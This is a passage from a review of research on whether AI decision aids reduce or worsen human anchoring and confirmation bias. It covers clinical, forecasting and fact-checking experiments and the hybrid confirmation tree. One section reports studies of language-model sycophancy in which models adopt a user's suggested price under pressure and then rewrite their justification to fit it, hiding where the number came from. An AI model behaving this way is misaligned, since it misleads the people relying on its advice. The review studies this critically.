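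Reasons may also persuade people when they shouldn't. Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) report experiments in which 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI and different kinds of explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* summarises the version published in August 2026. Explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. These experiments still showed people the AI's verdict, so they don't test evaluative AI, but they give reason to doubt that more supporting material always makes people more critical.

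Using several sources of evidence might help. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose software that represents the evidence as arguments about competing hypotheses. Models with different sources and styles of reasoning could then challenge each other's evidence. This is a research agenda rather than a tested system. Models trained on similar data might still make the same mistake.

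### Income estimates and a hidden shift

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each stranger and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence on each side. Kornowicz hid it by default because the menu in the house price experiment had opened on the evidence for "low", which could have acted as an anchor.

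| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the evaluative group did only slightly better than that. However, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and each person made only four estimates. The AI scored 0.178, not much better than people without help, so no design had much room to improve accuracy. The differences in time are clearer, as all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people who had no help or only a recommendation.

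About 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. Most participants opened the evidence for both sides within a few seconds, so they showed little sign of looking only for support. But this was an easy test of selective search, because there were only two possible answers and evidence against one was evidence for the other. A doctor considering seven possible diagnoses could more easily neglect one.

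Removing the verdict also did not make people discuss the case more. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the strangers, compared with 66% of those who saw a recommendation and 55% of the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI. They may also have left out the facts because they could describe the AI's help instead.

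Miller predicted that people might prefer less work even if it led to worse decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinical setting, raises the same concern about the effort that evaluative AI requires. But participants in Kornowicz's experiment did not report a significantly higher mental workload with any of the designs.

#### Equal accuracy, different errors

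Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared recommendations with hypothesis-driven help in an online experiment with 290 participants, looking at how people reached decisions as well as how often they were right. Performance was the same with both designs, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a conclusion and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

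Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which measures separately how well someone can tell two situations apart and how much evidence they require before choosing an answer. Suppose a doctor detects 80% of fractures and wrongly diagnoses a fracture in 20% of intact wrists. If the doctor becomes readier to diagnose a fracture but no better at reading X-rays, those figures might rise to 87% and 29%. With equal numbers of broken and intact wrists, accuracy barely changes, from 80% to 79%, but many more patients get unnecessary casts.

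In signal detection theory, "bias" means any leaning towards one answer, justified or not, so a lower threshold does not necessarily reflect anchoring bias. Even so, Benk and Miller's result shows that two designs with equal accuracy can affect patients differently.

### Working through the same steps

An AI can also help by dividing a question into smaller ones. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, had 233 people judge ten factual claims, half of them true. A system built on older language models, including GPT-3.5, split each claim into three parts and checked each part against passages from Wikipedia. Its final answers were right for seven claims and wrong for three.

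All four groups used AI-follow. One group judged each claim in a single step. Another did the same, but the AI's verdict came with its three parts and its answer to each. A third group judged the three parts themselves before seeing the AI's answers. The last group did this too, and also rated how useful each passage was. The published results for each claim give these averages for final accuracy:

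| | One step | One step, AI's parts shown with its verdict | Person judges the parts | Person judges the parts and rates the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (7 claims) | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| AI wrong (3 claims) | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| All claims | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |

He and colleagues conclude that working through the parts can beat one-step advice when the AI is misleading. Accuracy rose on two of the three misleading claims, from 9% to 26% and from 59% to 63%, but fell from 33% to 15% on the third, so the average hardly changed.

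The AI had misjudged all three claims. The two on which people improved were false, and the third was true. Across all ten claims, people who judged the parts got 69% of the false ones right, compared with 66% in the one-step group, but only 63% of the true ones, compared with 75%. Judging the parts therefore seems to have made people more inclined to answer "false" rather than better at telling true claims from false ones. With only five claims of each kind, quirks of individual claims could also explain the pattern.

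One reason to expect such a shift is that a claim is true only if all three of its parts are true, so wrongly doubting one part is enough to reject it. Participants judged the parts correctly 73% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, they would confirm all three parts of a true claim only 39% of the time (0.73³). The AI's verdict presumably helped them do better than that. One true claim, about a chief's naval service, had a part that the passages neither confirmed nor refuted. Accuracy on that claim was 80% in the one-step group but 50% among people who judged the parts, even though the AI's verdict was right.

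When people's initial judgement was right and the AI's verdict was wrong, those who saw the AI's parts without judging them first kept their answer 47% of the time, compared with 73% in the one-step group. The extra detail may have made the wrong verdict look better supported. People who judged the parts themselves first kept their answer 65% of the time, so doing that work seems to have offered some protection.

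He and colleagues also split the participants who had judged the parts into two halves by how accurately they did so. The more accurate half judged 70% of the claims correctly, and the other half 58%. People who are good at checking parts are probably good at checking whole claims too, so this difference doesn't show that the method helped them. Even the more accurate half did no better than the one-step group. Asking people to rate every passage was meant to make them more careful, but it increased their mental workload and lowered their accuracy.

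## Dialogue with the AI and adjustment by the user

A doctor who thinks an item in a list of evidence is wrong usually can't do anything about it. Interactive designs let the user reply to the AI or change something, and the AI's output may then change. These designs are the main "dynamic patterns" in the argument about timing, but they include three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it could reduce bias | How it could add to bias |
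|---|---|---|
| The AI asks questions, such as what the doctor makes of the smooth bone edges | The doctor examines the evidence before seeing an answer to anchor on | A question about one detail can steer the doctor's search towards the idea behind it |
| The doctor and the program argue over "fracture" and "no fracture" | Contrary evidence is harder to skip | The doctor may grow more attached to an answer by defending it, or the program may give way to a wrong one |
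| The doctor changes the program's inputs or output | The doctor may find that the program's answer depends on a mistake | The doctor may try changes until the program agrees, or start from its number and move too little |

Most experiments on these designs measured accuracy, reliance or people's opinions of the AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about anchoring or confirmation bias. An exception is the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, in which an assistant that asked questions instead of giving answers did not significantly reduce anchoring on a random number.

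### Questions instead of explanations

An AI that classifies a statement as logically flawed can explain why, or it can turn the same information into a question and let the person draw the conclusion. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches with 204 participants, who judged the logic of socially divisive statements. Participants who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those who received explanations or no feedback.

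The AI in this experiment was always correct, so its questions were never based on a wrong classification. A hospital's program will sometimes be wrong. If it misclassifies an X-ray as a likely fracture and displays the question "Do you see the dark line near the joint?", the doctor may look for a crack that isn't there. Another doctor could probably guess the classification from that question alone, so the question may anchor almost as strongly as an answer. The question "What would you expect to see if this were only a sprain?" reveals less about the classification.

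An experiment in which the AI classifies some statements wrongly would show whether people resist a misleading question better than a misleading explanation. Accuracy on valid statements matters too, because people who become more suspicious of every statement also catch more of the flawed ones.

### Arguing over a disagreement

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that lets people discuss their disagreements with an AI. They tested it with 153 Americans who had been admitted to a graduate programme. After a practice case, participants predicted whether four applicants would get an offer. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the AI predicted only half of them correctly.

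One group worked alone. A second group used AI-follow, with an explanation of how much each fact about the applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters, had contributed to the AI's prediction. The third group first rated how much each fact helped or hurt the applicant, then saw the AI's ratings next to their own and could discuss any of them in a chat. A language model wrote the replies, using information from a separate prediction model and its training data.

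| | AI-follow with explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Switch rate | 51% | 23% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per case | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

All of these differences were significant except the one in underreliance. However, the discussion group was not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. Its advantage over the AI-follow group may therefore have come mostly from giving little weight to an AI that was no more accurate than a coin toss. The median weight of advice was 0.085 in the discussion group and 0.538 in the AI-follow group.

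A weight that low could be a sign of confirmation bias, if participants were defending the ratings they had just entered. It could also mean that they had found good reasons to distrust the AI. Of the 48 people in the discussion group, 21 said the discussion helped them identify problems with the AI, and 15 said it helped them reflect and notice their own mistakes. The experiment's measures of accuracy and reliance can't distinguish between the two explanations.

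With a better AI, the same reluctance would make decisions less accurate. For the doctor who is right 70% of the time and the program that is right 85% of the time, a drop in the switch rate from 51% to 23% for both right and wrong advice would lower accuracy by about four percentage points (0.28 × 0.15). Ma and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold when the AI performs well.

It is also unclear whether arguing caused the difference, because the discussion group also rated every fact before seeing the AI's view and spent seven times as long on each case. Adding a group that rated the facts but had no chat would show how much the discussion contributed. Ma and colleagues say that answering first counters anchoring, but both groups with AI answered first, so the experiment has no AI-first group for comparison.

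Discussion did let people challenge the AI's reasons. The AI raised an applicant's chances by 11 percentage points if they were from the US and lowered them by 4 if they were from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants identified biases of this kind. The AI-follow group had no chat in which to object, so we can't tell whether fewer of them noticed.

#### How far the AI gives way

The AI could change its mind as well. After hearing an argument about one of the facts, the system revised the AI's rating of it with this formula:

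new AI rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × person's rating] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the system's score for the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI rates an applicant's grades as adding 30 points to the chance of an offer, and the person rates them as subtracting 10. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two ratings get equal weight and the AI's rating moves to +10. If S is 0.2, it moves only to +20.

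Under this formula, an argument can move the AI towards the person but never further away. That is sensible when the person knows something the AI doesn't. But if the system gives a high score to a fluent defence of a wrong answer, the AI will move towards that answer.

Nineteen participants said the updates made them feel the AI listened to and respected their opinions, while 11 thought it changed too much. One participant could not tell whether the AI had responded to the argument or followed a rule to move towards the user's answer. This matters because the AI's shift supports the user's answer only if a bad argument would not have caused the same shift.

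### An AI that argues the other side

A devil's advocate has the opposite problem, because it objects whether or not the person is right. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier designs of this kind. Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue against either an AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion in group decisions. In another experiment, the AI listed the features of a text that counted against the person's preferred classification. This had both advantages and disadvantages compared with a recommendation or a balanced analysis.

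Objections should make one-sided search harder, but their effect on accuracy depends on which answers people abandon. Out of 100 X-rays, the doctor in the running example starts with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the objections persuade the doctor to change a fifth of each, 14 right answers are lost and 6 wrong ones are corrected, so accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. To avoid lowering accuracy, the share of wrong answers changed must be at least 70/30, or about 2.3, times the share of right answers changed.

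The ratio is only 1.2 on hard X-rays, where the doctor is right 55% of the time, but 19 on clear ones, where the doctor is right 95% of the time. A devil's advocate is therefore much safer on hard cases. Conditional advice has an advantage because the program objects only when its answer differs from the doctor's, so the objection itself is evidence that the doctor may be wrong. A devil's advocate objects every time, so the doctor can learn only from the content of its arguments.

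### Feedback on the person's own reasoning

In their own experiment, Reicherts and colleagues compared an AI that gives recommendations with one that comments on the person's reasoning. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. They chose among 31 exchange-traded funds, bundles of shares bought and sold like a single share. They first built a portfolio without help, then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

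Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o and responded only once per revision. RecommendAI listed funds to add or remove when participants pressed a button. ExtendAI required participants to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into that text about issues such as risk and overlap between funds. The researchers had instructed ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
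|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions. The evidence is weak, since the increase in the number of countries varied widely between participants, and the balance across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. They reported only descriptive statistics because the study was exploratory.

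The researchers also suggest that the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied could be a form of overreliance on RecommendAI. But they had invented the later prices and designed both assistants to ignore the invented market news that participants read. Disappointment with the outcome may therefore be a poor measure of the quality of the decision.

The experiment didn't measure anchoring or confirmation bias, but in interviews participants described something like both. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy" in ExtendAI's feedback. Another worried about becoming overconfident when the AI agreed. One participant said they followed RecommendAI's suggestions without much thought, which sounds more like automation bias than anchoring.

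Participants who were still making up their minds said they benefited from ExtendAI's feedback, while those who had already worked out a detailed plan reported little benefit. Some of these plans may have needed no improvement, but some participants admitted they had wanted to keep theirs. If this pattern holds more widely, feedback on a rough plan may do more to prevent confirmation bias than feedback on a finished one.

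### When the AI takes up the user's view

A person who explains a plan or argues a point also shows the AI which answer they prefer, and a language model may shift its answer to match, which researchers call sycophancy. This affected the second opinions in the trial with American physicians, where the model often repeated the physicians' diagnoses.

Sycophancy makes agreement less informative. In the running example, the doctor and the program agree on 64% of X-rays if neither influences the other, and matching answers are right 93% of the time. Now suppose the doctor argues whenever they disagree, and the program switches to the doctor's answer half the time, regardless of who is right. They then agree on 82% of X-rays, but matching answers are right only 79% of the time. If the program always switches, they agree on every X-ray and are right 70% of the time, which is no better than the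 doctor alone.

A doctor who still treats agreement as 93% reliable will be overconfident, even if they weigh evidence fairly. The false confirmation comes from the AI's behaviour, and any confirmation bias in the doctor adds to it.

Anchoring and confirmation bias can combine when a user asks a one-sided question. A doctor who asks a chatbot "Why is this only a sprain?" is requesting support for one answer and may receive nothing else. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, study this kind of risk in search systems built on language models, where it could narrow the range of information people look for. A conventional search engine selects from existing pages, but a language model writes its reply after reading the query, so the wording of the question can influence every sentence of the answer.

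#### A suggested price, before or after the model's own

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), tested how easily a suggestion changes language models' answers. They collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model priced a premium T-shirt from a description that included production costs, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. With no suggestion, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58.

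In the other runs, the researchers added a sentence saying that someone had suggested a particular price. The source ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. The models received this sentence either with the description or after they had recommended a price. In the second case, the researchers first asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" If the model did not adopt the suggested price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more assertively each time.

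The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price | Claude: suggestion first | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: suggestion first | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% above the model's own | 15% | 98% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| About 55% above the model's own | 0% | 64% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
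| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $10 (below cost) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Claude changed its recommended price, it also changed its reasons. In one conversation, it recommended $48 and described the shirt as a competitively priced basic. After the researchers said that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the same shirt as a luxury product. Someone who read only the final reply would see a confident analysis with no sign that the $160 had come from the prompt.

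Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a suggestion moves both models substantially more when it comes after their own recommendation. For GPT, this depends on whether one counts only exact matches or also near ones. When the description included a suggestion of $70, 85% of GPT's recommendations were within $2 of it. When the same suggestion came later, the published rates imply that only about 69% ended up that close, even after five challenges. GPT tended to settle near an early suggestion without matching it exactly, so counting only exact matches misses much of the early suggestion's effect.

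The two conditions also differed in more than timing. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt, and a model may respond to that doubt rather than to the timing. A fairer test would include a group of conversations in which the suggestion came second without any challenge.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the effect confirmation bias, although it is closer to anchoring. Some pull toward a manager's suggestion may be reasonable, since the manager could know something that the description omits. The pull is harder to justify at $160, a luxury price for a product the description places in a cheaper category. The study had no human participants, so it measured how suggestions changed the models' advice but not how that advice affected anyone's decision.

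A review of earlier research shows that models do not simply agree with everything. Several studies found that models trained on human feedback abandon correct answers when users challenge them. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that models can be overconfident in their first answers and still give too much weight to advice that contradicts those answers. According to Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), models are more likely to give way when the opposing view comes last in the conversation.

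Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an AI's answer, because the model may change a right answer as well as a wrong one. A doctor who wants an independent opinion would do better to start a new conversation and describe the findings without mentioning a preferred diagnosis.

### Changing the AI's inputs

Users can also influence an AI's answer by changing the facts it works from. A doctor might correct a patient's age to give the AI better information, or enter an age they know is false just to see how the AI behaves. A doctor who discovers this way that "no fracture" depends entirely on the patient's age has a good reason to give that answer less weight.

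Letting users change the facts an AI uses also makes it easy for them to search for agreement. Suppose the program uses seven facts, and changing any one of them has a 10% chance of reversing its answer, independently of the others. A doctor who dislikes the answer and changes each fact in turn has a 52% chance of finding a change that produces the preferred diagnosis (1 − 0.9⁷). If the doctor stops there and treats that result as support, the ability to change the facts has made confirmation bias worse.

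*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested such controls on three tasks, with 1,296 online workers in each. In two of the tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release before trial. In the third, they guessed people's professions from short biographies.

Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the most influential facts or words highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Both groups saw the AI's prediction before making their own (an AI-first design). Other participants had AI help only during training, or none at all.

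The controls did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce acceptance of wrong predictions in any of the tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, however, people with the controls were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. A hospital that judged such a feature by user satisfaction could therefore overestimate how much it helps patients.

For half of the defendant cases, the accuracy result alone would be weak evidence. Those defendants were younger than anyone in the AI's training data, and both the AI and people working alone were right only about 55% of the time, so a change in reliance would barely have affected accuracy. How often people accepted wrong predictions is more informative, because this would have fallen if the controls had helped them notice the AI's mistakes, and it did not fall significantly.

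In an exit survey, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their predictions. Those who had used the controls, in training or throughout, were more likely to name race and sex in one of the two tasks about defendants, and age and type of offence in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations might reinforce human biases. They mainly mean a fixation on demographic facts, which isn't the same as confirmation bias. They also acknowledge that race was an important predictor in the dataset where more people named it, so naming it might be partly justified.

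Researchers could measure confirmation bias by recording which changes people try and whether they stop as soon as the AI agrees with them. They would also need to know what each person believed beforehand. In a pilot study with 15 people, participants either left the controls alone or used them heavily. One participant understood how the controls worked but not what to do with them.

### Changing the AI's forecast

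Instead of changing the inputs, people can take the AI's number as a starting point and adjust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018). Jason Collins later drew on their experiments in his argument about anchoring. Participants predicted school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts.

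| Permitted changes | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts greatly increased how many chose to use it, and a limit of 2 percentiles worked about as well as a limit of 10. On average, people who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2. The groups that could make changes were more accurate overall because more of their members used the model. The choice to use the model measures willingness to use an algorithm. People made it before seeing any of the model's forecasts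 for the test, so it can't be a result of anchoring.

A fourth group in the first experiment saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 among people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues write that this group seemed to anchor on the model, and that anchoring improved their accuracy by preventing very large errors.

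Users who saw the model's forecast were about 56% closer to it than users who did not, so they gave it a weight of roughly 0.56. The appropriate weight would be 0.5 if the user and the model were independent and equally accurate, but the model appears to have been more accurate, since relying on it was associated with better results. The forecast clearly influenced users, but probably no more than it should have, so this is not evidence of anchoring bias.

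People who are free to change forecasts can make them worse, as Collins found among those who could alter ten forecasts by any amount. If each adjustment is limited to 2 percentiles, the average error can't rise by more than 2 percentiles.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third experiment with 818 people, who made a second round of forecasts after learning how well they had done in the first. Limiting how much people could adjust the model's forecasts led to better performance in the long run. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

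The same limit could be dangerous with a program that is usually accurate but occasionally makes a large, obvious error. Suppose the program displays a 5% risk of fracture for a wrist that is plainly broken, and the doctor can raise the figure by at most ten percentage points. The result is 15%, just below the one-in-six threshold for treatment, so the patient goes home without a cast. A hospital that limits adjustments would therefore need to let doctors disregard the program's figure when the X-ray clearly contradicts it.

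## Delegation and independent judgements

A hospital can also keep an AI program from influencing doctors by never showing them its answers. The doctor and the program can judge every X-ray separately, with a fixed rule to combine their answers, or the hospital can delegate each X-ray to only one of them. In both cases, the doctor sees no AI answer to anchor on and has no reason to defend a first answer against one. The doctor also loses any benefit from good advice, so these designs make sense only if misused advice does more harm than good advice helps.

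### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose a rule for combining separate judgements, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer stands.
3. If they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer judges the case, and that judgement is final.

Suppose that doctors are right about 70% of X-rays and a program about 80%, and that all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

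- The first doctor and the program are both right: 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.
- The first doctor is right, the program is wrong and the second doctor is right: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.098.
- The first doctor is wrong, the program is right and the second doctor is right: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168.

The total is 82.6%, which is better than the doctor or the program alone. If h is the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, the general formula is

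accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first doctor and the program differ on 38% of X-rays, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 doctors per X-ray. A majority vote among doctors, with a third consulted only when the first two differ, would be right 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42.

The tree overrides the program only when two doctors independently contradict it. This improves on the program alone if two doctors who agree are more reliable than the program. Two 70% doctors who agree are right 84.5% of the time (0.49/0.58), so the tree improves on any program less accurate than that. With the 85% program from earlier examples, the tree is right 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the program alone.

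A hospital can also tune the tree to avoid the more harmful kind of error. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper from February, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) suggest moving the threshold at which the AI's probability counts as a yes. At the lowest threshold, the AI always answers "fracture", so a patient avoids a cast only if both doctors say "no fracture". If the doctors are equally accurate on broken and intact wrists, the tree then catches 91% of fractures but puts 51% of intact wrists in a cast. At the highest threshold, the figures are 49% and 9%. Thresholds in between give less extreme results.

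### The tree against advice

In their April paper, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using the same pooled data of over 41,000 decisions, in which people seldom took correct advice. No one in these experiments had used the tree, so the researchers simulated it by combining the AI's answer on each case with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged that case without AI.

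The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The gain comes from the one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in those cases. The last column combines the two rates, and the last two rows are for comparison.

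| How the disagreement ends | AI right (21 of every 100 cases) | AI wrong (13 of every 100 cases) | Right answers in these 34 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person decides | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| AI's answer always wins | 100% | 0% | 21 |
| First answer always wins | 0% | 100% | 13 |

The two groups behind the 34% and 71% figures are not comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure how stubborn advised people are. When the AI is right and the person disagrees, the person has already made a mistake on that case, while the tiebreaker is someone new who might not have made it. Advised people have the advantage when the AI is wrong, because those who disagree with it are already right. The comparison shows that a second person is useful, but not that confirmation bias made the first one keep a wrong answer.

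On these averages, the tree does no better than always accepting the AI's answer. In all six of the February paper's datasets, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, although it beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The tree is therefore most useful where the law or the public requires a person to approve each decision.

#### Telling good advice from bad

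Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, here applied to advice instead of to X-rays. Suppose that each piece of advice seems more or less credible to the person, and that right advice seems more credible on average. The person accepts advice that passes some cut-off. Two numbers describe this behaviour:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

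c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong. The second, c, measures reluctance to accept advice, and is positive for people who lean towards rejecting it and negative for those who lean towards accepting it.

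The model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised people would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. It also shows that what people needed to do to match the tree differed between tasks. In a dataset of hotel reviews, people trying to identify fakes were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and they would have had to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

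Berger and colleagues conclude that advised people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also accept too little advice. Judging by the averages in the table, the second problem seems to matter more. Advised people have a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. Tiebreakers have a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31, if siding with the AI counts as accepting its advice. They are hardly better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but they side with the AI far more often. An advised person with the same d′ but the tiebreakers' c would get 20.7 of the 34 cases right, almost as many as the tree, without a second person. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks, and because Berger and colleagues had to estimate the acceptance rates in four of the ten datasets by comparing separate groups. The practical difficulty is getting people to accept advice more readily,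 which the tree doesn't require.

Explanations usually did not make people as accurate as the tree. In 16 further comparisons, people saw AI advice with an explanation or other extra information. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were in the hotel review task, where a tiebreaker is little better than a coin toss.

### Where the tree does worse

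When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI, because both people have to be right to overrule the AI. Two doctors who are each right 70% of the time are both right only 49% of the time if their errors are independent. Across the datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If both gaps with advised people stayed the same, the tree's advantage over them would disappear once the AI was wrong in about 47% of cases. An AI that is accurate overall can still be wrong that often for one group of patients. If the AI nearly always misreads children's wrists, for example, children would be better off with a doctor working alone.

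The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases when experienced doctors identified growths in the colon, and in 49% of cases for the hotel reviews. People given advice had no second person to help, so part of the tree's advantage comes from extra staff. The advantage also depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. People did 5.6 to 17 points better in the tree than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping senior experts for the disputed cases.

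#### When errors overlap

The 82.6% in the example holds only if errors are independent, but two doctors with the same training will often make the same mistake. In the February paper, Berger and colleagues model this by having one person copy another's answer with some probability and answer independently otherwise. The copying is a simple way to represent shared habits and blind spots, though nobody actually copies.

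Suppose the second doctor repeats the first doctor's answer with probability k. The second doctor then sides with the first more often when the first disagrees with the program, whether the first is right or wrong. The program is 80% accurate and is right in most of these disagreements, so the repetition lowers the tree's accuracy to 82.6% − 12.6% × k. At k = 0.3, accuracy is 78.8%. Above k = 0.21, the hospital would do better to follow the program alone.

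Errors that the first doctor shares with the program go unnoticed, as they do when advice appears only on disagreement. In the example with independent errors, this happens with 6 of every 100 X-rays. The number rises if the program makes the same mistakes as the doctors. In five of the six February datasets, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's, which is why replacing one of three voters with an AI helped.

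#### What a simulation leaves out

Real tiebreakers, unlike the people in the datasets, would know that every case they see is disputed. They might take more care, or tire of a workload without easy cases. A tiebreaker who also learned the first doctor's answer could work out the program's, because on a yes-or-no question it must be the opposite. The first doctor might read less carefully, knowing that a mistake will usually lead to a second look. Reanalysing old judgements can't reveal any of these effects. Hospitals where two radiologists already read each mammogram would be an obvious place to look for them.

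### How radiologists misuse predictions

The case for separating person and AI is stronger if advice fails for reasons that are hard to correct. Agarwal and colleagues examined those reasons in an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists estimated the probability that each medical condition was present. The researchers compared these estimates with whether the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists was above 50%.

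Their model of how a radiologist combines the two sources has the same form as the formula for anchoring by Rastogi and colleagues:

log odds = b × (log of the AI's evidence ratio) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has b and d equal to 1, and works out the AI's ratio given what they have already seen. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.87 and b only 0.26. With b that low, an AI answer that should multiply the odds of disease by 5.7 multiplies them by less than 1.6. This underweighting is the opposite of anchoring on the AI, although the average may hide cases where the AI had too much influence.

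Giving predictions too little weight would not make anyone's decisions worse, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still gains something, or at least loses nothing. The harm comes from the second mistake, treating the prediction as independent of one's own reading. Suppose that 10% of wrists are broken, the doctor sees a suspicious line, and the program displays a 30% risk. If the program usually displays 60% when such a line is visible, 30% is a reason to doubt that the wrist is broken. A doctor who compares the 30% only with the 10% base rate will instead take it as further evidence of a fracture and become more confident.

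This happened with real X-rays. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a radiologist who ignores the overlap should respond:

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than justified | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
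| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

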